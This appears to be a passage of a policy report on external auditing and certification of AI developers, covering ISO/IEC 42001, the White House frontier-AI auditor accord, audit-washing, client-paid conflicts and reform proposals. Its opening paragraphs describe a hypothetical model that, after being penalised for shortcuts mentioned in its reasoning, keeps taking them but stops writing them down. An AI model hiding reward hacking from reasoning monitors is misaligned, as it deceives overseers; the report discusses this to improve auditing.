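A process auditor could find the error if the training records showed that the penalty applied to the wrong text. The auditor could then ask who noticed, whether they reported it and what the developer did to prevent a repeat. If nobody had followed the company's procedure for such errors, that would be a nonconformity.

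The same auditor could also misjudge the effect, because a chart of the shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning would show an improvement. The auditor could find the hidden shortcuts only by comparing what the model wrote with what it did. An AAL-1 auditor would have access to the written reasoning and several versions of the model, so they could attempt this comparison if they thought to do it. An AAL-2 auditor could also check samples of the training logs and repeat some of the developer's own tests.

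If the developer never noticed its mistake, its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give outsiders no way to tell.

### Who will audit the six companies?

Demand for outside auditors is about to grow. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). The accord calls for internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and oversight by an independent committee of the board. According to Mascellino, the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

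The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors will also start before the minimum standards are due, so they may have little to audit against at first.

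The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the September accord, the external auditor is to assess whether the company's controls work. The December statement calls for the companies to form an internal team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Certification bodies are used to checking controls, but monitoring a model's safety requires people who can test it for dangerous behaviour, and probably continuing access to it.

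The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope, or might have helped design the controls under review. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and reports that state what the auditors left out. Schellman sells AI audits and has certified Anthropic, one of the signatories, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The concern is still justified, since nothing in the accord appears to stop a company from choosing a firm that has never tested advanced models.

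Other compliance auditors have a similar interest. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, calls for rules that would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, which gives auditors just over a year to prepare. The law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

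No TIC firm is publicly known to be bidding for the White House work. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists an employee of UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company, as a co-author, which suggests some interest but doesn't commit the company to the paper's proposal.

TIC firms could most easily take part as members of joint teams. Desai argues that these audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest that audit organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack expertise. Bureau Veritas or BSI could review governance and incident records while an organisation such as METR tested the models. In an American scheme, the accountants' body AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC already combine the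 two kinds of work by offering a SOC 2 examination together with technical tests of AI agents, which they repeat every quarter.

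## Is paid certification real assurance or assurance-washing?

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu popularised the term "audit-washing" in AI policy with *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. They warned that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may excuse harms it should have exposed. At the time, AI auditors had no agreed standard. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) called for auditors to disclose the key parts of their findings for peer review, and to be evaluated and perhaps accredited themselves. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms.

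Auditors now have ISO/IEC 42001 to audit against and ISO/IEC 42006 to govern how they audit. Critics have changed their charge, now also called assurance-washing, in response. They argue that a certifier can follow every rule and still issue a certificate that implies more safety than the audit established.

Critics say that companies market certificates as proving more than they do, and that certifiers are too lenient with the clients who pay them. These claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. For example, a company could pass a thorough audit and then exaggerate in its advertising what the certificate proves.

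### How companies word their announcements

Some of the announcements described earlier overstate what an audit can show. Bureau Veritas, for example, praised "world-class" governance at Dubai Police and promised "fewer operational incidents". The IBM vice-president's remark that the Granite models met "that bar" is the most serious overstatement for safety, because readers could take it to mean that the models had passed a test.

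Anthropic, by contrast, claimed certification only for its management system, and AWS only for named services. These few prominent examples show that overstatement happens, but not how often. Measuring its frequency would require comparing a random sample of announcements with the scopes on their certificates.

Omission may mislead more buyers than exaggeration does, because an announcement that doesn't state the certificate's scope, like the one for Dubai Police, lets readers assume that the certificate covers whatever AI they have in mind. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to act when a client refers to its certification in a misleading way. That rule offers less protection when the certifier writes the announcement, as Bureau Veritas did for Dubai Police.

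### Why a certifier might go easy

The company seeking a certificate chooses the certifier, pays it and can replace it. Suppose an auditor finds that the chatbot company from the earlier example has never assessed its product's impact on shoppers. The company must fix this before it can get the certificate, and it may lose a sale in the meantime. If it switches to a more lenient certifier, the first one loses the fees for this audit, the yearly surveillance visits and the recertification.

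An auditor paid by the client could favor that client without lying, by sampling fewer records, calling a problem minor or accepting a thin plan for fixing it. Outsiders would seldom notice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 itself describes payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reserve the term "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review. They therefore class a certifier working for its client as a second party, though they admit that the line can be hard to draw. ISO allows an independent certifier to call itself a third party even though the client pays.

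Certification firms also have interests beyond the audit fee. Many sell training courses and gap assessments, which tell a company what it still lacks before the audit. A firm that has told a client it is nearly ready may find it awkward to fail that client later. BSI is both a national standards body and a certifier, so it gains in both roles when a standard becomes popular. Bureau Veritas's use of an AWS testing tool creates another conflict, because a harsh result for a client's chatbot that runs on an AWS model would reflect badly on AWS's own product. None of this proves that an audit was lenient, but a buyer would want to know about it.

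### What the certifiers say in reply

Certifiers can point to rules that address several of these conflicts, including the ban on advising clients and the limits on cutting audit time. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier that has carried out internal audits of a client's management system must wait at least two years before certifying it. Accreditation bodies watch some audits in person and can suspend a certifier that breaks the rules.

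Defenders of paid certification also point to reputation. A company the size of Bureau Veritas has thousands of clients, so no single AI certificate matters much to it, but a scandal over one client could cost it far more than that client's fees. However, a local manager with a sales target may weigh the risk differently, and clients who want an easy audit may value a reputation for leniency.

These rules restrict what else a certifier may sell to a client, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The clearest evidence on whether this matters in practice comes from outside AI.

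### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. For the plants in the study, a private auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system already had safeguards much like those that AI certifiers cite. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification with the regulator every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports.

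Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants. They left about half under the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, chosen at random, they changed the rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
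- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously low ones. The new rules reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

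Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the old system also paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At these prices, some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

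Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes in their experiment as a package, so they couldn't tell how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, higher fees or rechecks. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that client payment alone caused the false reports. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries, although they name certification to ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, as another market where the client chooses and pays the auditor.

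AI audits differ from pollution audits in ways that could make them either more reliable or less. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether an impact assessment is good enough. Rechecks would therefore catch an AI auditor who skipped the work more easily than one who was too generous. The law required Gujarat's plants to be audited, and they had little reason to care about the audit's quality, whereas a software company trying to impress a bank may prefer a strict and respected certifier. But the Gujarat reports went to a regulator that could impose heavy penalties, while an ISO/IEC 42001 report usually goes only to the client. The effect seen in Gujarat probably runs in the same direction for AI audits, but there is no basis for assuming that 29% of AI certificates are false.

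### Rana Plaza and the limits of scope

Two of the firms now selling AI certification were involved in inspections that preceded major disasters. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The Canadian retailer Loblaw sold clothes made there and had hired Bureau Veritas to conduct "social audits" of its suppliers. These audits covered working conditions but not the building's structural soundness.

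Survivors and victims' relatives sued Loblaw, its parent company George Weston and Bureau Veritas in Ontario. The Ontario Superior Court dismissed the case, *Das v. George Weston Limited*, in 2017, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018. The courts applied Bangladeshi law, under which most of the claims were filed too late, and found that Bureau Veritas had not taken on a duty to inspect the structure. The case ended before trial, so no court ruled on how well Bureau Veritas had done the work it was hired to do.

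The retailer, not the factory, hired the auditor, so payment by the audited company can't explain this failure. The problem was the audit's scope, and AI audits can fail in almost the same way. An auditor can examine everything in the contract and still miss the most serious danger because nobody asked about it. The invented software company, which left its hiring tool out of its certificate, is a small example. Paying auditors independently would not fix this unless they could also widen the scope.

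### Brumadinho and pressure to sign

The collapse of a mining dam near Brumadinho, Brazil, in January 2019 fits the claim about lenient auditors more closely. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale, and its collapse killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable four months earlier.

The subsidiary's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly starts to flow like a liquid. A factor of 1 means a dam is on the point of failing, and experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. An internal email that later became public shows that one of the engineers expected Vale to press the firm to sign. Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale had replaced another engineering company that refused to declare the dam stable. In 2020 they charged employees of both Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. TÜV SÜD has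 denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

If the prosecutors are right, every part of the mechanism was present: the client chose, paid and pressured the inspector, and had already switched inspectors once. But we can't tell from one disaster how often inspectors give in to pressure. The comparison with AI certification is also limited, because the declaration concerned the dam itself, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how an organisation manages AI.

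The dam engineers had a number to compare with a recommended minimum, so outsiders could later see how small the margin was. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such minimum, so an AI auditor who gave in to a client might leave no evidence of it.

### Does certification reduce AI failures?

Evidence from factories and dams can't show whether certified AI companies cause less harm. A researcher could compare incidents before and after certification, or compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones. But careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, which would make it look more effective than it is.

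*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications built on language models, along with 12 regulatory and standards documents. It found that researchers had mostly argued for accountability mechanisms rather than measured them, and that the field had no shared measures of accountability. Its subject was wider than ISO/IEC 42001, so it doesn't settle whether certification works. But it weakens the argument that reputation keeps certifiers strict, because customers can punish a lax certifier only if they can see that its clients fail more often.

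### Better auditors: the British plan

The British government has concentrated on the quality of auditors, with an economic goal as well as a safety one. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thought that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to AI adoption.

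The government considered three ways to raise quality, which the accountants' body ICAEW describes in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025).

| Approach | Who or what gets approval | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual auditor | Few suitable qualifications exist, and AI changes quickly |
| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit | The cost may shut out small firms, and methods may go out of date |
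| Accreditation | The assurance firm, through UKAS | Few technical standards exist to assess it against |

The government thought it might be too early for a regulated profession. In June 2026 it launched a consortium under BCS, the professional body for IT, to prepare for one. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's first-year work includes a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for the information auditors need from clients.

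Britain has since changed government, but the programme seems to have survived. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, told an audience in October that he now sits in cabinet as AI minister (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). *One year on* (2026), a September notice from the technology trade body techUK, describes work on the code and the skills framework as under way and reports the launch of a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. The £11 million innovation fund appears to be late. ICAEW expected applications to open in spring 2026, but techUK was still discussing the fund's opening in September.

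Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, treated both the roadmap and the fund as current in November. They want the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, to help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure. The institute would need a wider mandate to do this. UKAS would certify the firms that meet the requirements, giving public bodies a list of suppliers.

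Groves and colleagues support making AI assurance a profession but don't expect certificates for auditors to be a "silver bullet". Their 15 interviewees, who worked in or knew the field, agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but disagreed about how to apply those skills and who should certify them. Some also thought that standards could narrow an audit too much, which can happen when an auditor only works through a list of clauses.

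A better-trained auditor is more likely to notice a bad test or a missing risk. But Gujarat already required its auditors to have degrees and experience and to recertify regularly, and false reports were still common. The British plan could improve auditors' competence without changing who chooses and pays them.

### Changing who pays, and auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues go further in their proposals for frontier AI. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and developers to use standard contract terms that stop them from shopping for a favourable auditor. People who move between AI companies and audit firms would face a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

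It also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. This non-profit body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB can investigate and fine auditors, but companies still pay the firms that audit them. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

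A Gujarat-style scheme for ISO/IEC 42001 might have companies pay a standard fee into a fund, an accreditation body assign the certifier, and a second team repeat one audit in five without warning. Certification would cost more, and a company that disliked its assigned certifier could give up the voluntary certificate or buy an unaccredited one. The scheme would be easier to enforce where the law already requires an audit, as Illinois will for large frontier developers from 2028. It would also need auditors who could handle any client assigned to them, and few firms can examine an advanced AI model.

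### Who gains from stricter rules?

One objection to BSI's warning about a "wild west" of AI auditors is that BSI sells accredited audits and would profit from stricter rules. BSI is also well placed to influence those rules. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists it as a founding member of the consortium, alongside UKAS, which charges certifiers for accreditation. BSI has separately recruited MPs and peers as "Parliamentary Champions" to promote standards and assurance against them (BSI, 2026).

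The consortium also has members with other interests, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, and BSI's commercial stake doesn't make its warning false. An unaccredited firm can sell a worthless certificate, and the Gujarat case shows that such markets can fail badly. But the stake is a reason to look at which rules BSI and its competitors support. Qualification and accreditation requirements burden small rivals most. Random assignment, surprise rechecks and published audit findings would also burden the large certifiers, so their support for those measures would be more convincing. BSI could start by publishing how often its auditors refuse, suspend or withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.
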